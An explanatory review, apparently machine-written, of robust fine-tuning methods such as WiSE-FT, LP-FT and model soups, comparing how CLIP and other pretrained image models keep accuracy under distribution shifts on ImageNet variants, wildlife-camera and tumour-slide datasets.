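# How Far Robust Fine-Tuning Results Extend Beyond Image-Text Models and Natural-Image Shifts

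## What robust fine-tuning is and how its success is measured

Robust fine-tuning means adapting a pretrained machine-learning model to a task while protecting its accuracy on data that differs from the adaptation data. It is needed because developers build most large models in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a large and varied collection, such as images and captions from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a much smaller set of examples for the task. The pretrained network is called the backbone, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

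Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on new examples that resemble the fine-tuning examples, but accuracy can fall when the new examples look different, which is called distribution shift. For example, a team that tunes an animal classifier on one set of wildlife cameras will eventually run it on cameras elsewhere, with different lighting and backgrounds. Researchers therefore test a model on both the reference distribution, which is the kind of data they tuned it for, and a shifted distribution, which is related data that differs in some known way. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tune it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The tuned network correctly classifies 98%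 of new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 82% of those in STL, a similar set from another source.

### Classifying images without training on the task

Most of the evidence on robust fine-tuning comes from image-text models, especially OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

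A model with this skill can sort images into classes it has had no labelled examples of. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text network embeds the resulting sentences, and the image network embeds the picture. The model predicts the class whose sentence embedding makes the smallest angle with the image embedding. The wording affects accuracy somewhat. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the bare word "crane" does not separate them. The template alone added 1.3 points to CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

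CLIP used in this way, with no further training, is a zero-shot model. The best version reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. When Radford's team then fitted a new output layer to those pictures, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy across seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Robust fine-tuning aims to achieve this kind of gain without reducing accuracy on shifted test sets.

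### The ImageNet variants

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took ImageNet as the reference distribution and ran their main tests on five shifted versions of it:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set whose makers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
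- ImageNet-Sketch holds about 50,000 sketches covering the ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A holds unaltered photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on four of these five test sets, adding only iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures.

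All five are natural shifts, meaning the images are unaltered. Synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur, are easier to produce but are a poor substitute. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to fool a model, the correlation was about zero. Some authors also use "robust fine-tuning" for defence against such attacks, as in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). That paper takes its title from FLYP, an earlier method that keeps CLIP's image-caption matching objective during fine-tuning.

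Papers often average accuracy over the five variants, which hides differences between them. In the CLIP experiment above, the new output layer raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the near-copy of ImageNet, but lowered it by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. Scores on ImageNet-A follow an unusual pattern because of how its creators selected the images. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for stronger models each additional point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

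### The main methods

WiSE-FT, from the paper by Wortsman and colleagues, begins with ordinary fine-tuning. It then averages every weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. The paper recommends α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. Averaging can work here because the two networks share a starting point. Averaging networks trained from separate random initializations normally gives a network that performs poorly.

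Many backbones have no output layer for the new task, so developers attach one with random weights. If they then train everything at once, the backbone's features change a lot for inputs like the training examples and much less for other inputs, and the output layer learns to fit only the changed features. Kumar and colleagues address this with LP-FT, short for linear probing then fine-tuning, which freezes the backbone, trains the output layer alone until it is good, and only then trains the whole network.

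A model soup is a model made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes the same pretrained model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and then averages the results. A uniform soup includes every run. A greedy soup starts from the best run and adds another only if the average does no worse on held-out data. That data comes from the reference distribution, so the shifted test sets don't affect which runs are included.

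The oldest idea is to penalize distance from the pretrained weights. Ordinary weight decay adds a term to the training objective that pulls all weights toward zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) instead pulls them toward their pretrained values w₀ with the penalty (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², where λ sets the strength of the pull. A new output layer has no pretrained values, so it keeps the ordinary penalty.

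LP-FT and the distance penalty can be applied to almost any pretrained network, but WiSE-FT as first described needs a backbone that can do the task before fine-tuning, and most cannot. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues adapted WiSE-FT to backbones pretrained on ImageNet alone by averaging the model after linear probing with the model after LP-FT. This is a reasonable substitute, but the linear-probed model has already learned from the reference data, so a failure of this version is not direct evidence against the original method.

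### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness when taken alone, because a model that is better at ImageNet is usually better at its variants too. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 ordinary models, trained only on the standard ImageNet training set and with no special attention to robustness. ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly. They proposed to credit a model only with what it achieves beyond that prediction, and called the excess effective robustness:

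ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ref(f))

The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given reference accuracy. To fit it, one first converts accuracies to the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), on which the ordinary models fall close to a straight line. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. One then fits the line, logit(β(x)) = w·logit(x) + b, and converts its predictions back into accuracies.

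Relative robustness is simpler. It is the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings, compared with the same model without the method:

τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f)

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that for ordinary models the odds of a correct answer on shifted data are a quarter of the odds on reference data (w = 1, b = −ln 4). A model with 80% reference accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 1 to 1, or 50% accuracy, on shifted data. Suppose also that plain fine-tuning produces a model with exactly these two accuracies, and that two other methods are compared with it.

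| | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Trend predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 | – |
| Method A | 60% | 40% | 27.3% | +12.7 | −10 |
| Method B | 90% | 65% | 69.2% | −4.2 | +15 |

Method A has high effective robustness but lowers accuracy on both reference and shifted data. Method B raises accuracy on both, but its shifted accuracy rises less than its reference accuracy alone would predict. Taori and colleagues found cases like Method A among the ResNet-50 variants they tested on neighbouring video frames. The variants trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should score above zero on both measures, and Singh and colleagues apply the same rule.

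Relative robustness also depends on what counts as "the same model without the method". *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports ImageNet-R scores of 77.6% for zero-shot CLIP, 65.6% for plain fine-tuning and 71.4% for FLYP. FLYP scored 5.8 points above plain fine-tuning but 6.2 points below the model with no fine-tuning. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the one with zero-shot CLIP shows whether the backbone kept its original robustness.

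A deeper problem with effective robustness is that it needs a large pool of ordinary models and a clear trend among them. Without that trend, β means little. The problem gets worse away from ImageNet. Singh and colleagues note that earlier work found such a trend for iWildCam, but that the evidence conflicts for Camelyon, a set of tissue scans from several hospitals.

The measure also depends on which test set is used as the reference. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models that they had trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to look robust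 when the reference test is unlike its training data, because its low score on that test lowers the predicted accuracy it has to exceed.

Their correction predicts accuracy under shift from two reference test sets, one for each source of training data. Models trained on LAION, another image-text collection, had exceeded the single-test prediction by an average of 6.0 points over four ImageNet variants. With the two-test prediction, the average excess was 0.0. This is strong evidence that part of the robustness credited to image-text models was an artefact of measurement, but it does not settle whether the same is true of fine-tuning methods. The correction requires knowing what each model trained on, so it cannot be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data is private. Shi and colleagues also drew no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training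 distribution of an averaged model. Relative robustness avoids this difficulty as long as both models share a backbone, but it mixes robustness with general improvement.

### Robustness and retention

Both measures concern the task the developers tuned for. If they tune CLIP on ImageNet, a robust model will still recognise a lemon in a pencil sketch. Retention means keeping abilities on other tasks, such as telling car models apart or recognising a forest in a satellite photograph. A method could succeed at one and fail at the other, since testing a model on lemon sketches doesn't test its knowledge of cars.

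Li and colleagues contrast lifelong learning, where a model learns tasks in sequence and must stay good at all of them, with transfer learning, where only the new task counts. They designed their distance penalty for transfer learning, where keeping pretrained knowledge helps with the new task when examples are few. Different papers can therefore use the same formula to raise target accuracy, protect against distribution shift or prevent forgetting, and success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Many studies report only one of these outcomes. *The Geometry of Robustness* reports more, with results on the ImageNet variants and, separately, an average over eight other datasets.

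### Where a gain could come from

Radford and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy rose with no benefit under distribution shift. They could not say with confidence whether this was specific to some combination of CLIP, ImageNet and the shifts they had studied. The same doubt applies to the methods that address this problem. Wortsman and colleagues expected WiSE-FT, one such method, to work in other fields, such as language, but tested it only on image classification.

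A gain on the ImageNet variants has at least four possible sources. The method may protect pretrained abilities in general. The backbone may be unusually easy to protect, for instance because it starts with a working classifier for the task. The pretraining data may already have included images like the "shifted" ones. Taori and colleagues raise this possibility for models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. These models did very well on ImageNet-R, but their training data may have included many paintings and sculptures. Finally, the choice of reference set or variants may make the method look better than it is. Only the first source gives much reason to expect the same gain in a robot's controller or in a model that scores a chatbot's answers. Experiments that change the method while keeping CLIP and ImageNet fixed cannot distinguish the first source from the other three.

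## The original experiments on image-text models and ImageNet variants

The evidence for robust fine-tuning starts with a 2021 study of WiSE-FT and a 2022 study of LP-FT. The backbones and test sets they used matter because later papers largely copied their set-up.

### WiSE-FT on CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues ran their main experiment on the best version of CLIP, ViT-L/14@336px, a large image network that takes pictures 336 pixels wide. They built its output layer from CLIP's embeddings of the class names and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet before averaging the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

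| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the five distribution shifts by 4.8. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, and fell on the other four, with the largest drop, 12.3 points, on ImageNet-A. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights then raised the shift average by 8.3 points, to 3.5 points above the zero-shot model's. The averaged model beat the zero-shot model on all five shifts, though by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R, and it also beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

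The result holds across a range of α. The team tried values in steps of 0.05, and every value from 0.45 to 0.75 produced a model that beat both parent models on ImageNet and on the shift average. A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, showed the same pattern, with shift averages of 58.1 for the zero-shot model, 53.8 for the fine-tuned model and 63.0 after averaging the two.

Plain fine-tuning is an unstable baseline because its accuracy under distribution shift depends heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step). With ViT-B/16, a tenfold cut in the learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points. A developer who looks only at ImageNet scores would miss the larger change. In these experiments, no learning rate, training length or distance penalty matched the best trade-off from WiSE-FT. The only method that did was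 another kind of weight averaging, which takes a running average of the weights over the steps of training.

Averaging helps partly because the two parent models make different mistakes. This is easiest to see when only the output layer changes, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Wortsman and colleagues found that each model gives its top class a wider lead than the other does on the kind of data it handles better, which is ImageNet for the fine-tuned model and shifted data for the zero-shot model. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model is more likely to be right.

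It is unclear how much of the gain depends on fine-tuning. The team also averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, which other researchers had trained separately. With equal weights, the shift average rose from 62.3 for EfficientNet alone to 75.9, while performance on ImageNet fell by 0.3 points. CLIP had not been fine-tuned here, so the gain could not have come from repairing damage that fine-tuning had done to it. A large gain can come simply from including a robust zero-shot model, which many backbones outside the image-text family can't provide.

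### Other shifts and other backbones in the same study

Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts beyond the usual five ImageNet shifts. Two use video frames, and two more, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, are newly collected versions of CIFAR-10. In FMoW, the task is to classify land or building use in satellite images, and the shifted score is accuracy in the worst region. iWildCam uses macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

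| Shifted test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video) | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust (video) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |

The two largest gains, on the video sets, are the least impressive because the zero-shot model still beat the averaged one. Only the output layer was trained on those sets, and WiSE-FT recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On the other four sets, fine-tuning had already improved accuracy under shift, and averaging improved it further. The FMoW and iWildCam results are the most useful for judging how far the method extends, because zero-shot CLIP is poor at both tasks. Averaging in a zero-shot model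 that scores 15.5 raised the iWildCam score from 39.9 to 46.1, a gain that is hard to explain simply by the zero-shot model's correct answers carrying over.

The study also covered backbones other than CLIP, including BASIC-L, a larger image-text model from Google. Fine-tuning lowered BASIC-L's average accuracy under distribution shift from 84.1 to 76.3. Using α = 0.5 raised it to 83.4, still slightly below the zero-shot score. With α = 0.2 it reached 85.0, above the zero-shot score, and ImageNet accuracy still matched the fine-tuned model's. The best α therefore varies between backbones.

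Only one backbone in the study, a ViT-H/14, had no contrastive training on image-text pairs. Google researchers had pretrained this very large image network on JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images with about 18,000 classes. To get a zero-shot classifier from it, Wortsman and colleagues matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand and copied the corresponding output weights. They counted every image from the other 27 classes as an error for both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. At α = 0.8, weight averaging raised average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 2.2 points over fine-tuning and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points.

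This is good evidence that WiSE-FT does not require training on captions. It is weaker evidence that the method works for pretrained networks in general, since this one also had a working ImageNet classifier before fine-tuning. The gain was also much smaller than CLIP's. One reason is that there was less lost accuracy to recover, since fine-tuning alone raised the JFT model's average on the shifted datasets from 65.3 to 69.8. ALIGN, another Google image-text model, didn't lose robustness on average either (74.6 before, 75.0 after). Fine-tuning may harm these backbones less than it harms CLIP, but the experiments also used a peak learning rate for both that was one-sixth of the CLIP default. Given how much the learning rate mattered for CLIP, the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

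Wortsman and colleagues suggest that later work extend beyond image classification to object detection and language. They also leave open how to choose the best α for a particular target.

### LP-FT and its mixture of backbones

Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on ten shifted test sets, and on half of them the backbone was not an image-text model. Several of the shifts also differ in kind from the ImageNet variants. In Living-17 and Entity-30 the classes stay the same but the subtypes change, so a model trained to recognise bears from black bears and sloth bears is tested on polar bears. In DomainNet the model is trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In FMoW it is trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. In the table, MoCo is a pretraining method that uses images without labels or captions, and the scores are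 accuracies on the shifted data.

| Shifted test | Backbone | Plain fine-tuning | Output layer only | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL (tuned on CIFAR-10) | MoCo-v2, ImageNet photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2, ImageNet photographs | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2, ImageNet photographs | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2, ImageNet photographs | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
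| FMoW | MoCo-TP, satellite images | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| DomainNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Four ImageNet variants, average | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Average of all ten | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

(The 60.6 for LP-FT on the ImageNet variants follows from the ten-test average and the six other scores.)

Compared with plain fine-tuning, LP-FT raised average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 9.6 points and reference accuracy slightly, from 85.1% to 85.7%. Training only the output layer raised the shifted average by 6.9 points but lowered reference accuracy to 82.9%.

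LP-FT's gain over plain fine-tuning differed widely between backbones. It averaged about 15 points on the five test sets with a CLIP backbone and about 4 on the other five. The method clearly helps outside the image-text family, but the CLIP results account for most of the overall average gain.

The datasets differ as well as the backbones, so this split alone can't show that CLIP is the cause. Kumar's team made a fairer comparison on Living-17, where they tried three backbones on the same data. LP-FT gained 4.8 points with the MoCo ResNet-50, 9.7 with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 4.6 with CLIP ViT-B/16. Compared with MoCo, the CLIP ResNet-50 roughly doubled the gain, while the CLIP ViT-B/16 left it about the same.

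Kumar and colleagues' explanation of why plain fine-tuning does worse under shift than training only the output layer requires good pretrained features and a large shift. To test the first condition, they switched to an older MoCo model with ImageNet accuracy 10% worse. Plain fine-tuning then beat training only the output layer on Living-17's shifted data, 71% to 66%. They also chose backbones to suit the datasets. For the satellite task, they used a network pretrained on satellite images, and they write that fine-tuning might do better with ImageNet pretraining. The ten test sets therefore represent cases where the backbone already fits the task, and a developer with an unusual task may have no such backbone. Kumar and colleagues' theorem also assumes good pretrained features.

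### The same test five years later

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet remains the usual test. *TRACER* (2026), which proposes another way to regularize CLIP, calls fine-tuning on ImageNet and testing on the five variants "standard practice". *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler models and tests it with two CLIP backbones on the same five variants. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) still includes LP-FT and WiSE-FT among its baselines.

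The margins between methods have become very small. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) propose SAE-FT in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry ideally stands for one visual concept, such as "ladder" or "red paint". The team trains one on zero-shot CLIP and freezes it. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalizes both changes to an image's embedding that the dictionary can't express and the appearance of concepts that zero-shot CLIP had not found in that image. The model can still give existing concepts more or less weight.

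With CLIP ViT-B/16, SAE-FT averages 64.6% over four ImageNet variants (all but ObjectNet), against 64.4% for WiSE-FT. Its lead on ImageNet itself is larger, 82.9% to 81.7%. A much simpler penalty, on the squared change in the embedding, reaches 64.5% on the variants and 82.8% on ImageNet. The SAE-FT paper calls the gains over direct regularization "marginal" and argues for the method mainly because it makes the changes easier to interpret.

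They also estimate that plain fine-tuning keeps 19% of the zero-shot model's dictionary concepts, WiSE-FT 43%, the simple penalty 67% and SAE-FT 78%. The last three have almost the same accuracy under shift. The WiSE-FT figure may be too low because the dictionary fits its embeddings poorly, but accuracy on the variants still looks like a crude guide to how much of the original model fine-tuning preserves.

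Results outside ImageNet are less settled. On iWildCam, Morelli and colleagues report that WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 scored 30.8 on the shifted test data, below the 35.6 they list for plain fine-tuning. The best α reached 33.1. The plain fine-tuning score comes from an earlier paper, so the two runs may differ in more than weight averaging. In 2021, WiSE-FT gained 6.2 points on this dataset with a larger CLIP model.

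Baselines taken from other papers are a problem on ImageNet too. Four papers report plain fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16, all with ImageNet accuracy between 81.3% and 81.7%. Their average accuracy on the same four variants is 48.1% in Kumar, 54.1% in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025), 54.9% in Wortsman and 59.1% in Morelli. Some of the spread has a known cause. For example, Kumar's team started from a random output layer, while Wortsman's started from one built from the class names. But when baselines differ by 11 points, a 0.2-point lead of one method over another is meaningless unless the same team ran both under the same conditions.

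When one team runs all the experiments, holding the backbone and data fixed is a sound way to compare methods, because any difference in scores must come from the method or its settings. These experiments used that design to establish that CLIP can gain accuracy on ImageNet without losing it on the variants. The design can't show what would happen with another backbone.

Yuan and colleagues extended the original setup slightly by varying the architecture, but they still used only CLIP models. Their method penalizes differences between the outputs of the tuned and original models on artificially altered images, and rewards the tuned model for giving the same answer before and after the alteration. Of the six earlier methods they compared it with, two beat zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on the shifted datasets with ViT-B/16, one did with ViT-B/32, and none did with a ResNet-50. The new method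 beat that average with all three architectures, by 2.4 to 3.6 points.

The ranking is open to doubt. CaRot, one of the six, averages 58.9 with ViT-B/16 in Yuan's runs but 63.7 in the table Morelli's team compiled, which is higher than the 63.0 of Yuan's own method. The penalty on distance from the pretrained weights also seems to have acted much more strongly on some backbones than on others. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.8 points with ViT-B/16 and raised it by 1.4 with ViT-B/32. Some of the apparent effect of architecture may therefore come from tuning. Still, if six published methods can fail to preserve the robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50, their success with CLIP ViT-B/16 is a weak basis for predicting how they will affect a network outside the CLIP family.

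## Repeat tests on other image collections and other pretrained models

Several teams have since tested the same methods on other image collections and pretrained models. The methods often still help, but the dataset and model affect how much they help, and sometimes whether they help or hurt.

### Wildlife cameras and tumour slides

In 2023 Singh and colleagues tested robust fine-tuning on three datasets: ImageNet with its five variants, iWildCam and Camelyon. In iWildCam, the shifted images come from cameras at new locations. In Camelyon, the model must detect whether a small patch of a tissue scan contains tumour, and the shifted patches come from a different hospital. The researchers also varied the number of labelled images, using about 1,400, 13,000, 26,000 and the full 130,000 for iWildCam, and 3,000, 15,000, 30,000 and the full 302,000 for Camelyon.

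The table compares CLIP and MSN, two backbones with the same ViT-B/16 architecture. MSN was trained on ImageNet photographs without captions or labels, by learning to group a partly hidden image with its complete version. The values are relative robustness in percentage points after tuning on the full datasets.

| Method | Backbone | ImageNet variants | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
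| LP-FT | MSN | −0.6 | −0.2 | +7.5 |
| WiSE-FT | MSN | −0.9 | −5.9 | +12.7 |
| Model soup | MSN | −10.6 | −0.1 | +11.7 |
| LP-FT | CLIP | +13.8 | −6.1 | +11.3 |
| WiSE-FT | CLIP | +16.4 | +4.8 | +14.2 |
| Model soup | CLIP | +4.3 | −4.8 | +9.5 |
| None (zero-shot) | CLIP | +10.8 | −23.2 | −28.5 |

The baseline in every row is the MSN model without any of these methods, so the CLIP rows reflect both the method and the switch in backbone. The CLIP fine-tuning scores for ImageNet also come from earlier papers, so only the iWildCam and Camelyon results are new evidence on how these methods work with CLIP.

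On iWildCam, none of the three methods helped MSN, and WiSE-FT clearly hurt it. With CLIP, only WiSE-FT beat the baseline, and it did so at every training-set size. It also scored 10.9 points higher than LP-FT on the same backbone. However, the comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning of CLIP, so it doesn't show how much of WiSE-FT's success came from averaging the weights.

The methods look better on Camelyon, where they all beat the baseline with both backbones. But CLIP's best result there came from WiSE-FT with α = 1, which in the WiSE-FT formula means the fine-tuned model with no averaging, so it is a result for ordinary fine-tuning. (α = 1 can't mean the zero-shot model, which scores 51.6% on shifted data in a two-class task.) The gains from the other methods also depended on having enough data. With 15,000 images, the methods did not improve MSN's shifted accuracy, and with CLIP,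 neither LP-FT nor the model soup beat the baseline.

We can't tell from this experiment whether WiSE-FT lost accuracy with MSN on iWildCam because of MSN's features or because MSN has no zero-shot classifier. In place of the usual average with a zero-shot model, Singh's team averaged the linear-probed and LP-FT weights. This substitute still pulls the backbone halfway back to its pretrained state, but its output layer learned from images taken by the training cameras and may have picked up their backgrounds and lighting. Running the substitute on CLIP as well would have helped to separate the two causes. The substitute can improve accuracy in other settings, since it raised MSN's shifted accuracy by 12.7 points on Camelyon.

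CLIP was also not the best starting point for these images when labels were scarce. Singh's team froze each backbone, trained a classifier on top and averaged the results over the three smaller training sets. On Camelyon's shifted data, DINO, another backbone trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, scored 84.3%, while CLIP scored 77.3%. On iWildCam, the two were within a point.

### When the pretrained model can barely do the task

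Four teams have tested WiSE-FT with CLIP on iWildCam, with conflicting results. Wortsman's team and Singh's team reported gains. Morelli's team reported a loss against a baseline from another paper. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) added WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 to each of their baseline methods. It helped all of them on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles, but not on iWildCam.

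Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. Wortsman's team used a larger CLIP model and scored it with macro F1, while Singh's team used average accuracy per class and had no plain CLIP baseline. Still, two of the three tests with the smaller ViT-B/16 model showed no benefit, so a developer can't count on getting a benefit.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues suggest that this happens because many robust fine-tuning methods pull the model toward a fixed anchor, its pretrained weights. Mixout, for example, randomly swaps some of the weights back to their pretrained values at each training step. A fixed anchor helps when the pretrained model already suits the task, but hinders training when the model has a lot to learn. Their own method, GMixout, periodically replaces the anchor with a running average of the weights so far. They report that it beats both Mixout and model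 soups across five image benchmarks. This supports their explanation, although GMixout also changes how often the swaps happen, so the moving anchor may not account for all of the improvement.

Some models have such low zero-shot accuracy on specialist images that fine-tuning has little to preserve. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven image-text and multimodal models on three datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. Most of these models take an image and a written question. The team tried three wordings of the question for each, and the table gives the best accuracy of the three. CLIP had only one prompt.

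| Model | iWildCam (animals) | FMoW (satellite) | Camelyon (tumours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 14.0 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, large | 13.7 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 1.9 | 18.2 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.9 | 10.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.4 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 25.6 | 58.1 |

Guessing would score 50% on Camelyon, so several of these models could not usefully recognise tumours. InstructBLIP's 68.0% is also unreliable, since the other two wordings gave 50.6% and 50.0%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate what current systems can do. But they show that preserving the zero-shot model's robustness is a meaningless goal for some combinations of model and task.

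Ordinary training matters more in these cases. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then tuned on each dataset averaged 70.9% across the three, while the smaller CLIP model averaged 25.8% with no tuning. Simple image alterations during training also raised a pretrained ResNet-18 from 61.6% to an average of 68.3%, more than most of the specialised methods in the study achieved.

Averaging can still help when the zero-shot model is weak, as the original WiSE-FT result on iWildCam showed. The pretrained weights can hold useful visual features even when the model can't match them to the right class names.

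### Tuning on each ImageNet variant in turn

Instead of tuning on ImageNet itself, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, tuned each model on one variant, tested it on the others, and repeated this for every variant. They used the five natural variants and three synthetic ones: ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur. With n datasets, the score after tuning on dataset i is

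RIᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − A_pre⁽ʲ⁾)

where Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the tuned model's accuracy on dataset j and A_pre⁽ʲ⁾ is the accuracy before tuning. This is relative robustness with the pretrained model as the baseline, so a positive score means that tuning on one variant improved the average on the rest.

Two of the methods come from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights, most heavily for those that mattered most to the old task. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the model to keep giving outputs similar to its old ones. The study's model soup averaged four sets of weights equally: those of the pretrained model and those produced by plain fine-tuning, EWC and LwF.

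The table gives the mean score over all eight tuning sets for five of the 15 backbones. The first four are ViT-B/16 networks, and the two ImageNet networks among them also used AugReg, which combines image alterations with regularization.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI CLIP | LAION-2B CLIP | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 | −5.2 |
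| Output layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −11.2 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 | −8.9 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 | −5.8 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 | −5.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 | +1.2 |
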